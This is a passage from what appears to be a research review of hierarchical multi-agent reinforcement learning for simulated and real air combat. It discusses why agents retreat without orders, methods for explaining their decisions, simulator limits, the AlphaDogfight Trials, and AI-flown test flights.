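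The easiest experiment is to count how often aircraft retreat without being commanded to. IDSIA's published code can run fights between teams of any size with no commander and every aircraft on the fight policy. The experimenter would first have to define a retreat, for example as 30 consecutive steps in which the aircraft points away from its opponent and the distance between them grows. If retreats are as common at two against two as at five against one, they probably aren't caused by too little training in lopsided fights.

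Researchers can also use the code to compare fight policies from levels 3, 4 and 5. Opponents at the later levels fly with learned policies, which should make duels more even and attacking less attractive. If the reward causes the retreats, they should probably become more common from level 3 to level 5, though other changes in training could have the same effect.

To find out whether a retreat is useful, researchers could save the simulation at the moment an aircraft turns away and replay the fight from there many times. In half the replays, the aircraft would carry on as before. In the other half, a simple script would steer it towards the opponent for a while. Comparing the average reward and number of wins in each half would fill in the middle columns of the table and show how much fleeing helps or hurts the team.

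Researchers can test the causes only by retraining the fight policy with one change at a time, using several random seeds for each. They could remove the penalty for being destroyed, use opponents that never flee, or include lopsided fights. Including lopsided fights might not require much new data. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in 2 per cent of the training levels, their agent became far better at going for it.

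More training will help only if the aircraft flees because it lacks training. If fleeing earns a higher reward, practice in lopsided fights will make the aircraft better at fleeing. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) similarly warns that making a system more competent can leave a misgeneralised goal in place and help the system pursue it. The Swiss researchers' suggestion also faces a technical obstacle. According to IDSIA's instructions, the training program for the fight policy supports only two against two, because of how the software library sets up the centralised critics. Starting some fights with one opponent already destroyed might get around this, but would give practice only at two against one. Training at five against one would require changing the program.

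## What explanation methods show about why an agent attacks or flees

One advantage of a separate commander is that people can read its choices. A flat agent outputs only turns, speeds and shots, while a commander's output amounts to a short order, such as "attack the nearest opponent" or "escape". Someone reviewing a lost fight can check the log of these orders to find when an aircraft switched from one to the other.

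The log records exactly which low-level policy was running, but not why another neural network chose it. It also doesn't record what the aircraft did next. Selmonaj and colleagues discovered by watching the fights that some aircraft fled without being commanded to. A command log would have listed those aircraft as attacking.

A log is more informative when people wrote the rules behind it. Dantas and colleagues control their simulated fighters with a behaviour tree, a branching set of hand-written rules that determines what the aircraft does. Separate branches cover avoiding collisions, reacting to threats, returning to base, patrolling and flying in formation. The learned policy replaces only the branch for engaging an opponent. An engineer can therefore look up the rule that made an aircraft return to base, but has to interpret a neural network to work out why it turned away during an engagement.

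In *Explaining Strategic Decisions in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Aerial Combat Tactics*, the Swiss researchers Selmonaj, Antonucci and colleagues (2025) argue that a lack of explanations limits the use of agents trained with multi-agent reinforcement learning in sensitive military settings. They review explanation methods for these agents and adapt several to different simulated air-combat scenarios. They hope the results will help with strategic planning and with training military personnel. SUPSI reports that the research won the best paper award at a NATO symposium. In the abstract, the researchers claim insight into the models' behaviour but mention no test of whether the explanations helped anyone predict it.

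### Splitting up the expected reward

Reward decomposition is one explanation method that researchers have worked out in detail for dogfights. It splits the Q-value of each action according to where the reward comes from. An action's Q-value is the total discounted reward an agent expects if it takes that action now and then follows its usual policy. Many agents calculate a Q-value for every available action and take the one with the highest.

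Saldiran, Hasanzade and colleagues (2024), in *Towards global explainability of artificial intelligence agent tactics in close air combat*, applied this to one-on-one fights in two dimensions. Their agent has nine actions, which combine changes of speed and heading. At every step it earns a reward for pointing at the opponent, for being behind it and for keeping a suitable distance, with weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. A separate network learns to predict each kind of reward. For an action a in situation s,

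Q(s, a) = Q_pointing(s, a) + Q_behind(s, a) + Q_distance(s, a)

and the agent takes the action with the highest sum. These are the numbers the agent really uses to choose, which is an advantage over explanations that somebody fits to a finished network afterwards. They may still be bad forecasts.

Suppose an agent with rewards for survival, position and kills turns away from an opponent. Its networks produce these values, which are invented for illustration:

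| Term | Turn away | Keep attacking | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | −0.20 | −0.90 | +0.70 |
| Position | 0.90 | 1.00 | −0.10 |
| Kill | 0.15 | 0.60 | −0.45 |
| Total | 0.85 | 0.70 | +0.15 |

Turning away scores 0.15 higher than continuing to attack because the gain in survival outweighs the lost chance of a kill. Position is by far the largest term in the total for turning away, but it doesn't explain the choice. Only the differences between the actions affect the choice, and the agent's estimate for position is slightly higher if it keeps attacking.

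The split doesn't show whether the danger is real. If the agent loses 2 points when its aircraft is destroyed, a survival term of −0.90 corresponds to a 45 per cent chance of destruction, ignoring discounting. Replaying the attack many times from the same moment would show whether that estimate is right. If the opponent destroys the aircraft in about 45 per cent of replays, the agent has judged the risk correctly and the reward does favour retreating. If it happens in only 10 per cent, the survival term should have been −0.20, which would make attacking worth 1.40 and the retreat a mistake.

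### What the split revealed in dogfights

Saldiran and colleagues first examined single decisions. In one, the agent slowed down and turned right with the opponent ahead and within range. The split of its predicted reward suggests that it expected to keep pointing at the opponent while staying behind it. However, the values for the other actions were almost the same, even for speeding up and turning right, which should have carried the aircraft in front of its opponent.

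This surprised the researchers, but it has a fairly harmless explanation. A Q-value estimates the return if the agent makes one odd move and then goes back to its usual policy, and one short step of bad flying does little harm if the next step can correct it. Nearly equal values are still a practical problem, because people can't learn much from comparing the nine of them. The values also fluctuated from moment to moment.

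To get a more stable result, Saldiran and colleagues divided the possible positions into offensive, defensive, neutral and head-on regions, and calculated each reward's average share of the expected total. In one of the defensive regions, where the aircraft faces away from an opponent that is pointing at it, the reward for pointing at the opponent had the largest share. The researchers remark that a person might have expected getting behind the opponent to matter more. As in the worked example, though, a large share is little evidence of why the agent chose an action. The reward for pointing could be equally large for all nine actions, and then it would not affect the choice.

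Their comparison of mirror-image situations is more convincing because it doesn't depend on what the shares mean. The simulator treats left and right the same, so the agent should value a position and its mirror image equally, but it didn't. The researchers then flew two mirrored fights against a target flying straight. The agent turned sharply left and closed in during the first fight, but in the second it turned sharply right and stayed at a distance. Twenty seconds into the second fight, the distance term was highest for speeding up and turning left, but the agent slowed down, mainly because of the term for being behind the target.

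The method helped locate the fault, since a recording of the flight would not have revealed that conflict between the terms, but it was not needed to detect that a fault existed. The team started using explanation methods because one of their earlier agents, flying against itself from symmetrical positions, had done better in some regions than in others.

The asymmetry was worst at 2,000 metres and shrank as the aircraft got closer. This may be because the training fights began with the aircraft within about 1,000 metres of each other, which would have given the agent less practice at longer distances. The study does not report retraining the agent, so no cause has been confirmed by experiment.

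Using the method on the Swiss aircraft would be harder, because their policies don't choose actions by comparing Q-values. Researchers could train one critic to predict survival and another to predict kills, but this would explain the actor's choice only indirectly, through the critics' forecasts. The survival estimate might also drop because of an opponent that the critic can observe but the fight policy cannot. The explanation would then attribute the retreat to a threat that the aircraft could not have reacted to.

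Engineers could instead replace the network with a model that is easier to read. EASN's 2026 newsletter item *European Initiative for Collaborative Air Combat Standardization* describes how partners in a European air-combat project extracted decision trees from neural networks that solved a path-finding problem for several agents, a much simpler task than a dogfight. Saldiran and colleagues are sceptical of this approach in general, because a tree that matches the network's performance may be too large to be any easier to understand.

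### Asking what would have changed the decision

Another way to explain a decision is to compare it with an alternative. The tool in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023) shows the outcome of the agent's action beside that of an action it rejected. Researchers have also tried counterfactual scenarios on a simulated fighter jet that learns when to engage.

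To compare a retreat with an attack, the program has to make the aircraft attack for long enough that the attack succeeds or fails. If the program forces the attack for only one step and then hands control back to the policy, the aircraft will probably turn away a step later, and the outcome will look almost identical to that of the original retreat.

*RACCER* (2023) looks for situations in which the agent would have acted differently, favouring those the agent could have reached. Such an explanation might be that the aircraft would have attacked if the map's edge had been three kilometres further away. This would help researchers investigate uncommanded fleeing, because they could vary each suspected cause separately.

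In a team, one aircraft may act as it does because of another. Boggess, Kraus and Feng write in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* that most existing explanation methods assume the agents are under central control. For agents that act separately, as the Swiss aircraft do, they propose summaries of which agents cooperate on which task and in what order, and answers to "when", "why not" and "what" questions about particular agents. In air combat, a "why not" question could be "Why did this aircraft not attack?"

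Comparisons also help test whether a label is related to the behaviour it accompanies. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (Rountree, Verma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that labels every picture of a cardinal "has red plumage" but recognises the bird by its crest. The label describes the bird correctly but is the wrong explanation of how the program recognises it.

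To address this, they attach new layers to a finished network that route every output through a few concepts people understand. In one test, an aircraft follows a manoeuvring leader, and the concepts are climb, dive, lead pursuit (pointing ahead of the other aircraft) and lag pursuit (pointing behind it). The researchers change the internal representation of one concept, hold the others fixed and measure how much the pitch and roll commands change. Training penalises the network if a concept that should be absent affects the output, or if the concepts that are present can't together reproduce the right output. However, the new layers only imitate the original policy, so the explanation can be no more accurate than the imitation.

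A similar test could be applied to the commander's log without any new training. Researchers could replay a retreat that began under an attack command, once with that command and once with an escape command. If the aircraft flies away in much the same way both times, the command had little effect on the retreat.

### Whether explanations help people predict an agent

No published study appears to have tested whether explanations help people predict what an air-combat agent will do in a new situation, or help pilots make better decisions. Saldiran and colleagues describe their explanations as easy for users to interpret, but did not test them with users. Inquirer Tech's *Chinese air combat AI can explain its actions* reports that a system from Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an lets an experienced pilot pinpoint its errors. Helping pilots find errors is a more useful goal than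 reassuring them, but the report gives no measurements.

Experiments with simpler games provide some evidence that splitting up the reward helps people understand an agent. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), participants had to identify which rewards most influenced an agent's decisions in a driving simulation and in Pac-Man. Those who saw the reward split into its components did better in both. Video summaries of important moments helped only in Pac-Man, and showing them alongside the components worked no better than showing the components alone.

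*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), an earlier experiment, is especially relevant to fleeing. It describes a game-playing agent with a fault that the researchers call "paranoia". They traced the fault to an algorithm that learns while it explores and includes the agent's random mistakes during training in its estimates of risk. The agent can therefore overestimate the danger of a position once training is finished. Only eight participants noticed the fault, and all eight had seen the agent's expected rewards. Participants who saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that influence the network, were better at noticing how the agent changed its behaviour when it predicted that it would die.

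The Swiss policies also learn from their own exploratory actions, so they may have become somewhat too cautious in the same way. Nobody has checked, but this possibility is another reason to compare the expected risk of an attack with the actual risk.

*RACCER* includes a test of whether people can predict what an agent will do, which is more demanding than testing whether they know what it prefers. Participants studied ten situations with explanations, then predicted the agent's actions in ten more without any. They predicted better after seeing explanations designed for reinforcement learning than after seeing those from a rival method. The test compared the two kinds of explanation only with each other, so it doesn't show how much either improves on watching the agent without explanations.

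None of these participants needed professional knowledge. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), by contrast, air traffic controllers commented aloud while two programs managed a simulated sector, with a display of which aircraft each program considered relevant. The controllers could see that one program was treating a faster aircraft catching up with a slower one as a risk, although their speeds differed by only 12 knots, and concluded that the program was too cautious. An instructor would need to make a similar judgment about a fighter that keeps fleeing, but the sessions were meant to improve the displays and did not measure whether controllers made better decisions with them.

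*Model Cards for AI Teammates* (2025) describes an experiment that could measure this. Participants work with an agent in an aerial surveillance game, some after reading a document about its behaviour and others after practising with it. A quiz asks what the agent will do in particular situations, such as whether it will detour to identify nearby targets on its way to an area it was commanded to search. The researchers also record the game score to see whether people who understand the agent better score higher.

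An air-combat version could show pilots the moments before a possible retreat and ask whether the aircraft will carry out an attack command. One group would see only the command log, and the other would also see the split rewards. Both groups would then fly new fights in which they could overrule the commander. If the second group predicted retreats better but won no more fights, the explanations would be useful to engineers debugging the policies, but there would be little reason to put them in a cockpit.

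## How other groups divide control, and what their simulations leave out

Research on learned air combat has grown quickly. Pierron and Lahire searched Google Scholar for papers with both "air combat" and "reinforcement learning" in the title, and found 3 from 2017, 48 from 2023 and 38 from 2024. Their May 2026 survey compares 22 studies in a table. Ten of these cover teams of aircraft, and six have open code. The 2023 Swiss study is in both groups, and is unusual in mixing two types of aircraft.

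The table wrongly lists that study under combat beyond visual range. Selmonaj and colleagues write that they focus on combat within visual range, and neither of their cannons reaches further than 4.5 kilometres. The table also gives their training method as independent learning, although their critic receives the observations and actions of every aircraft. The survey omits both Swiss studies from 2025, so it misses the version with realistic flight physics.

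Other groups also train several policies and then a network that switches between them, as Lockheed Martin did for a single aircraft in the AlphaDogfight Trials. But they disagree about what the upper level should decide and how often, and some don't think both levels need to learn.

### Choosing for the whole team

The design most similar to the Swiss one is described by Kong, Zhou and colleagues (2023) in *Hierarchical multi-agent reinforcement learning for multi-aircraft close-range air combat*. Their aircraft fly in JSBSim and fight with cannons. The low level has three policies, which Pierron and Lahire label offensive, defensive and aggressive shooting. The high level chooses a policy and a target for each aircraft and can handle teams of different sizes.

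The Swiss commander learns from the kills and losses of the aircraft it is commanding. Kong and colleagues instead use a modified version of QMIX, an algorithm that learns the value of the whole team's combination of choices. It calculates this from a separate value for each aircraft:

Q_team = f(Q₁, Q₂, …, Qₙ)

The function f never falls when an individual value rises. Each aircraft can therefore pick the option with its own highest value, without negotiating, and the picks together are the best combination for the team.

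The drawback is that standard QMIX cannot represent some decisions about attacking together. Suppose two aircraft meet a strong opponent. The team gets 1 if both attack, −1 if only one attacks and 0 if neither does. The first aircraft should attack if the second does and stay away if it doesn't. But f requires one of the first aircraft's options to be at least as good as the other whatever the second aircraft does, so the network has to get one of these cases wrong. Which case it gets wrong probably depends on what teammates tended to do in training. The problem is smaller when an aircraft can observe that its teammate has already begun to attack, because its own values can then reflect this.

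### Choosing when to decide

In the two-dimensional Swiss system, a command lasts for ten steps unless one of a few hand-picked events ends it early. *Discovering Expert-Level Air Combat Knowledge via Deep Excitatory-Inhibitory Factorized Reinforcement Learning* (Piao, Yang and colleagues, 2024) argues that an agent that decides at fixed intervals can miss the best moment to act. Two aircraft flying straight at each other at 250 metres per second each get 2.5 kilometres closer in five seconds. An agent that can't reconsider during that time may miss a chance to shoot or to turn away safely.

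Piao and colleagues' agent learns the length of the interval along with the manoeuvre. Its timing mechanism is based on an idea from neuroscience, the balance between signals that trigger activity and signals that restrain it. A second part of the system splits each manoeuvre into an offensive or defensive component and an energy component, then learns the two jointly. This replaces the usual library of expert-designed manoeuvres, which they consider too predictable against an opponent with new tactics. They report a 62 per cent win rate and say the agent covers 2.85 times as much of the space of possible tactics. The win rate can't be compared with the Swiss ones because the opponents and the kind of combat were different.

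Deciding more often may also make an aircraft switch plans so often that it neither attacks nor gets away, and its teammates can't anticipate what it will do. For this reason, *DRG-MAPPO* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) returns to deciding at a fixed interval. Its high-level policy makes each aircraft a leader or supporter until the interval ends. When the researchers removed this commitment, the roles oscillated and performance fluctuated severely.

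Their fights are two against two at long range, with four missiles per aircraft. The trained agents' win rate peaked at 87 per cent during training but averaged 69.9 per cent in a tournament against other learned policies. The tournament figure is the better guide because the tournament included opponents with different tactics.

A team wins these fights if it has more aircraft left at the end, whereas a team in the Swiss studies has to destroy every opponent. Once a team is one aircraft ahead, it can win by staying out of range until the 800 seconds are up. That would be good tactics here, though it might count as uncommanded fleeing in the Swiss studies.

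### A learned manager with scripted units

Black and Darken (2025), in *A Hierarchical Hybrid AI Approach*, use reinforcement learning only for the upper level. They test their approach in a ground wargame on a board of 10 by 10 hexagons, so the results are only indirect evidence about aircraft. Each side has six or nine units and tries to hold one or two cities. Holding all the cities earns 24 points per phase (one side's turn), and a game lasts 40 phases. A side also gains points for damage to enemy units and loses points for damage to its own.

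A learned manager commands three units by choosing which of 49 areas they go to. The units follow hand-written rules. They move towards the area but stop to attack an enemy that comes within range. Inside the area they switch to a longer script, in which their actions depend partly on whether their side is stronger or weaker. The manager chooses again only when all its surviving units have arrived.

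Black and Darken trained five managers, each with a different random seed and its own set of ten scenarios. They then played 100,000 games per seed against an opponent that used only the script. For comparison, they had the script play against itself and also trained a network to control each unit directly. These are the mean scores, with the manager's gain over the script in the last column:

| Seed | Script alone | Direct learned control | Learned manager | Manager's gain |
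|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −20 | −572 | 692 | 712 |
| 2 | −64 | −366 | 671 | 735 |
| 3 | 162 | −334 | 580 | 418 |
| 4 | −117 | −693 | 13 | 130 |
| 5 | 263 | −1,051 | 493 | 230 |

Over the five seeds, the manager averages 490 points and direct control averages −603. The paper gives the script's average as −0.9, but the five scores it lists average 45. The discrepancy hardly affects the conclusion.

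The fourth manager scored only 13, but this was still 130 points better than the script, which scored −117 on the same scenarios. The script's low score suggests that these scenarios favoured the other side. The average gain is 445 points, equivalent to holding the cities for about 18 extra phases. Black and Darken report very strong statistical significance for every comparison, but their tests reflect the huge number of games. Treating the five seeds as the sample gives a 95 per cent interval of roughly 100 to 790 points for the average gain, so the benefit is probably real but its size is very uncertain.

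This experiment comes close to the one missing from the Swiss studies, because it compares similar low-level behaviour with and without a learned commander. But the manager's units also move as a group and wait for each other, which could help even if the manager chose areas at random, and Black and Darken didn't test a random manager. They also evaluated each manager on its training scenarios against its training opponent, so the scores don't show how well it would do in a new situation. Direct control was still improving when training stopped, and the researchers had expected it to do badly on a board this large.

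The scripted units can also depart from the manager's intention, but in the opposite direction from the Swiss aircraft. If the manager sends them to the rear, any unit with an enemy in range will stay and attack. The manager can't give new orders until every surviving unit arrives, so one unit that keeps fighting also delays new orders for the other two. But here anyone can find the cause by reading the script, and a programmer can add an exception for withdrawals.

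### What the simulators simplify

Half of the 22 studies in the survey's table use no radar. Several others use the closed simulator WUKONG, and the earlier of these give each agent perfect knowledge of where its opponents are, with radar needed only to lock on and guide missiles. This makes leaving a fight safer in simulation than in reality. A real aircraft with a forward-facing radar loses its view of an opponent when it turns away, and it may have to stop guiding a missile it has just fired. A policy trained with perfect vision doesn't learn to account for either loss. It may also attack too readily, because it never encounters an aircraft it hasn't detected. Better radar models would help, but Pierron and Lahire point out that the performance of military radars is usually classified, so open research can only approximate it.

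Most studies also pit equal teams of identical aircraft against each other. A policy trained this way never has to learn when it is outmatched, or whether it can outrun its pursuer. If the slower of the two Swiss aircraft types flees at 600 knots with the agile type 10 kilometres behind at 900 knots, the pursuer is within its 2-kilometre cannon range after about 52 seconds, so fleeing only delays the shot. Between identical aircraft at full speed, the gap would stay at 10 kilometres, and fleeing would be the right choice.

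The survey cites the study by Kong and colleagues as an example of symmetric fights, but in their abstract they report effective cooperation in both symmetric and asymmetric scenarios. Researchers may therefore have slightly more experience with uneven fights than the survey suggests.

Many simulations also simplify communication by assuming that teammates can always share what they know, although jamming or deliberate radio silence may prevent it. Kong and colleagues instead limit communication to a radius of 6,000 feet, or 1.8 kilometres. An aircraft whose teammate is three kilometres away then has to decide whether to stay without knowing what the teammate plans to do.

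The printed equations for DRG-MAPPO assume a perfect link between aircraft, because they give the acting network a summary of the whole battle and of every teammate's observations. Yet Liu and colleagues write that each aircraft acts only on local observations. In one of their recorded fights, the supporter flies straight ahead to draw enemy fire while the leader attacks from the side. If the link failed then, the supporter might keep acting as bait for an attack that was no longer coming, or turn away and expose the leader. Liu and colleagues report no test with a broken link.

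Closed simulators make these results hard to check. Sixteen of the 22 studies in the survey's table have no open code, and Dantas and colleagues say that they could not compare their agents directly with earlier ones because those run on different, mostly closed simulators. Small hidden assumptions in a simulator can matter a great deal. In one *BVR Sim* test (Sun and Tan, 2026), a missile took 36 seconds to hit a target 16 nautical miles away under one guidance rule and 28 seconds under another. Sun and Tan present this single case only as a sanity check, but a pilot who expected the slower missile would have eight seconds less than planned to get away. A policy trained in a simulator can likewise learn a distance for turning back that is safe only against that simulator's missile.

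Computing needs limit what researchers can find out about such errors. Lockheed Martin's team needed nearly a month to train its low-level policies and up to a week to train the network that selects between them, on a machine with 64 processors. Another group needed 18 to 21 days for each type of agent. With training this slow, few groups will repeat a run five times to see whether an odd retreat recurs. Slow training also gives them a reason to keep fights short and teams small. If a fight stops soon after an aircraft leaves it, the policy can't learn whether the opponent would have caught up or whether the aircraft should have returned to help.

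### What newer environments add

BVR Sim, released in August 2026, addresses several of these problems. It is open-source, uses JSBSim to simulate flight, and lets aircraft differ in type, weapons and radar. In one-on-one fights, it simulates 104 seconds of combat per second of computing time. The learned policy chooses changes in heading, altitude and speed, and when to fire. A conventional controller moves the control surfaces, and the simulator picks the target and the missile.

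Sun and Tan used this division to test what happens when only the lower level changes. They trained a policy in the F-16, froze it and let it fly five aircraft against a fixed scripted opponent, with 960 fights for each combination. The table gives the percentage of wins:

| Controller settings | F-16 | F-15 | F/A-18 | F-22 | F-4N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched to the aircraft | 52.8 | 47.4 | 22.0 | 80.1 | 32.5 |
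| Always those of the F-16 | 53.1 | 24.9 | 1.9 | 0.0 | 26.0 |

In the F-22, the same tactical policy won 80 per cent of its fights with the right controller and none with the wrong one. Only totals survive from these old runs, so they don't show how much the results would vary between training runs. But a gap of 80 points in 960 fights is not sampling error. A reviewer who looked only at win rates might blame the tactics, when the fault was in how the aircraft carried them out. The Swiss researchers face a similar problem when an aircraft flees under a fight command, but their lower level is a neural network, so there is no table of settings to correct.

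BVR Sim still simplifies radar and missiles, and its models of electronic warfare and communications are incomplete. It can be used to study uneven forces, and its code includes example battles with mixed teams of five, but Sun and Tan leave learning in such battles to future work.

The Brazilian framework of November 2026 gives each aircraft radar, a radar warning receiver, a data link and six missiles. Its hand-written rules can override the learned engagement policy, so an engineer can change the conditions for leaving a fight without retraining anything.

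However, a training fight ends as soon as such a rule takes over or any aircraft on either side goes down, so the learned policy never trains on what happens after a retreat. The team reward also includes no penalty for losing an aircraft, and it turns negative when the opponents have the better angles. A team in a bad position would therefore lose fewer points if the fight ended quickly, even through the loss of one of its own aircraft. The best policies earned high rewards, so they can't have relied much on ending fights early, but any such behavior would show up in the win rate and might not be visible in a reward curve.

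Dantas and colleagues trained each algorithm with five seeds, which is better practice than in most of the work described here. But they held altitude constant and used opponents that don't adapt. They warn that their policy may have learned to exploit a predictable enemy.

### Results that stay unpublished

Pierron and Lahire say that their survey is not exhaustive, and even an exhaustive one could cover only what researchers publish. Lahire works for Dassault Aviation, which builds the Rafale, but the survey's evidence comes from the open literature. Its table includes Lockheed Martin's agent, the runner-up in the AlphaDogfight Trials, but not the winning agent, from Heron Systems. Military laboratories can train with real radar data, but the open literature does not show whether they have found that tactics from simplified simulators work well or fail.

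Failures go unreported for more ordinary reasons. Selmonaj and colleagues eventually published a flat-agent comparison of the kind they had left out in 2023, but a group that abandons a project may never publish one. If ten groups tried a separate commander and only the four that benefited published their results, a survey would find four successes in four attempts. Uncommanded fleeing is even easier to miss because it may not show up in win rates, so the lack of reports in other papers is weak evidence that it doesn't happen in other systems.

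## From simulated matches against pilots to AI in real aircraft

All the published Swiss results come from simulators. Elsewhere, AI agents have steered real fighters since December 2022, usually with a pilot on board who can take over. The American flights grew out of the AlphaDogfight Trials, a simulated tournament that DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran in 2019 and 2020.

### The rules of AlphaDogfight

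Eight teams, from a four-person firm to large defence contractors, spent less than a year building agents to fly an F-16 in one-on-one dogfights, according to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020). JSBSim, which the Swiss researchers later used, simulated the flight physics. An agent moved the controls 50 times a second, and a fight lasted at most 300 seconds.

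The aircraft had no missiles, and their cannons didn't fire individual shots. Lockheed Martin's team gives the scoring rule in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*. An aircraft did damage for as long as it kept its nose within about one degree of an opponent between 500 and 3,000 feet away. The damage per second was

(3,000 − distance in feet) / 2,500

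This gives 0.8 at 1,000 feet and 0.04 at 2,900 feet, so a second of good aim counted 20 times as much at the shorter distance. An aircraft lost when its health reached zero or it flew below an altitude of 1,000 feet. If time ran out, the fight was a draw.

The simulator gave each agent the exact position, speed and orientation of both aircraft, which matters because the cone is so narrow. At 1,000 feet, an agent whose estimate of its opponent's position is 50 feet off to one side will aim almost 3 degrees wide and do no damage. A real aircraft never has such perfect information, as Aviation Today (2020) pointed out when it reported that a graduate of the Air Force weapons school had called the winning agent's targeting "superhuman".

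Overt Defense's *AI Pilot Beats Human in AlphaDogfight Trials Finale* (2020) shows Perspecta Labs' agent fleeing from one of the organisers' agents on the first day, and notes that the same tactic failed again on the second. Under these rules, a fleeing aircraft could at best draw, unless its pursuer flew too low.

### How Lockheed Martin's agent divided the job

Lockheed Martin's agent came second. Like the Swiss system, it has a high-level network, the selector, that switches between low-level policies. The researchers trained these policies first and then froze them. The selector chooses a policy ten times a second.

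It has three policies to choose from. The control-zone policy tries to get into the cone of air behind the opponent. The aggressive shooter attacks from any direction, including head-on, and receives more reward for aiming from close range. The conservative shooter receives the same reward for aiming from most distances, so it tends to hold a scoring position even when each second of aim does little damage. It also avoids the opponent's fire as much at long range as at short range.

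Each of these policies can win a fight by itself, and none is an escape policy, so the selector chooses only the style of fighting.

It's hard to tell how much the third policy helped. The team scored 13 successive versions of the agent by wins minus losses in 300 test fights. Versions with two policies scored 52 to 95 and versions with three scored 91 to 134, but the researchers changed other things along the way. The score rose by 16 points when they added the third policy, but they gave the selector a new reward at the same time. Two later versions that differed only by a day of training scored 18 points apart, so the 16-point gain could easily be luck.

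### Breaking off at 800 feet

In the final, Lockheed Martin's agent lost to an agent from Heron Systems, a small company in Maryland. Most fights began with a head-on pass in which both aircraft could do damage. Lockheed Martin's agent scored 7 per cent more hits overall, but from further away, so each hit did less damage. Inside 800 feet, it appeared to stop attacking and manoeuvre for a better position in the next exchange. Heron's agent kept attacking, and usually won with little health left.

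The researchers suspect that their training caused this. They had given both aircraft ten times the normal health, to provide more practice at shooting and being shot at. In such long fights, getting into a good position for later is worth more than doing a little damage now. The agent's inputs also left out how much health its opponent had left, so it could not recognise when holding its aim a moment longer would win.

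Their printed reward formulas suggest a more direct cause. The agent earned points for aiming at its opponent and lost points when the opponent aimed at it, and both amounts depended on distance. The table gives them as percentages of their maximum, using the selector's formulas:

| Distance | Damage per second in the contest | Reward for aiming | Penalty for being aimed at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 feet | 1.00 | 0% | 95% |
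| 800 feet | 0.88 | 2% | 100% |
| 1,000 feet | 0.80 | 50% | 100% |
| 1,500 feet | 0.60 | 100% | 100% |
| 2,900 feet | 0.04 | 50% | 100% |

At 800 feet, the agent could earn almost nothing by attacking but still risked the full penalty. Its reward therefore favored turning away, even though the contest awarded nearly maximum damage at that distance. The researchers write that the selector's reward resembles the contest's damage rule and that this keeps its strategies aligned with the scoring. That is true at medium range but not inside 1,000 feet.

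This is the best-documented case of an air-combat agent abandoning an attack it might have won, and it supports the suspicion that a reward can cause the Swiss aircraft to flee without a command to do so. In principle, a simple test would be to retrain the agent with a reward for aiming that holds up to 500 feet and see whether it still breaks off.

Whether the behaviour was a fault depends on what the agent is for. Lockheed Martin's team suggests it would suit real missions in which survival matters most and head-on attacks aren't feasible. This simulator counts a head-on pass as a win even if the winner has almost no health left, but a pilot would probably not want to take that risk in a real aircraft.

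### Two 5–0 wins over a pilot

Lockheed Martin and Heron each beat a human pilot 5–0. Pierron and Lahire's survey cites Lockheed Martin's win, while most accounts cite Heron's. The top four teams could each play a best-of-five match against a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 Weapons Instructor Course, and Lockheed Martin's team reports winning its match 5–0. DARPA reports the same score for Heron in the main event. Heron's opponent, call sign "Banger", was a District of Columbia Air National Guard pilot and recent graduate of the course, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial*.

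The pilot wore a virtual-reality headset. Its display showed figures such as the distance to the opponent, pointed towards the opponent when it was out of view, and flashed red when the pilot was taking damage. These aids helped, but the agent received exact measurements of the opponent's motion and could correct its aim 50 times a second. The pilot also couldn't feel the aircraft accelerate as he would in flight, though he was spared the physical strain of hard turns.

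Another advantage was that the agent's developers hadn't trained it to follow the rules that keep pilots safe in practice fights, as The Washington Times (2024) later reported. The agent could therefore fly straight at its opponent regardless of the risk of collision.

Five fights is also a small sample. An agent that wins only 55 per cent of the time against a given pilot still has a 5 per cent chance of winning five in a row. But the two sweeps together make it very likely that the agents were better at this game than the pilots they faced. The advance over NASA's hand-written program of the 1970s was that a network had learned to beat pilots in a detailed F-16 simulation while moving the controls itself.

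### The X-62A dogfights

The tournament was a preliminary to DARPA's Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme, which moved the agents into a real aircraft. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) describes the first flights, in December 2022. Four developers (EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory) flew different agents on the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that can imitate the handling of other aircraft. The opponents and weapons were simulated. A safety pilot was on board to take over if anything went wrong.

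DefenseScoop (2024) reports that the Air Force made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. In September, the X-62A flew against a human pilot in another F-16. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) calls this the first test of its kind within visual range. The test pilots increased the risk gradually, starting with the AI aircraft on the defensive, then letting it attack, and finally having the two aircraft meet nose to nose.

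The Air Force said the safety pilots could switch the AI off but never needed to during the dogfights, Fox Business reported in *Air Force confirms first successful AI dogfight*. Neither DARPA nor the Air Force Research Laboratory said who won.

These are the clearest public examples of a trained AI steering an aircraft in a real dogfight. The commandant of the Air Force Test Pilot School described the December flights as the first in which machine-learning agents controlled a fighter's flight path. DARPA's announcements don't specify each agent's internal design, so it's unclear whether any had a selector like Lockheed Martin's.

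### The Gripen E beyond visual range

The Swedish trials tested a different kind of combat, fought beyond visual range. On 28 May 2025, Saab's Gripen E fighter flew for the first time with Centaur, an agent from the defence company Helsing. Joint Forces News' *Saab Achieves AI Milestone with Gripen E* (2025) carries Saab's announcement of the first three flights. Centaur manoeuvred the aircraft and told the pilot when to fire, but did not fire weapons itself.

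The opponent was a crewed Gripen D, according to European Security & Defence (2025), and Nordic Defence Sector reports that a safety pilot in the AI-controlled aircraft was ready to take over. Saab also changed the mission conditions during the trials and withheld essential data from the agent, according to GovConExec. This made the trials more demanding than AlphaDogfight, where the agents had complete information. Saab has not published whether Centaur did worse without the data, or by how much.

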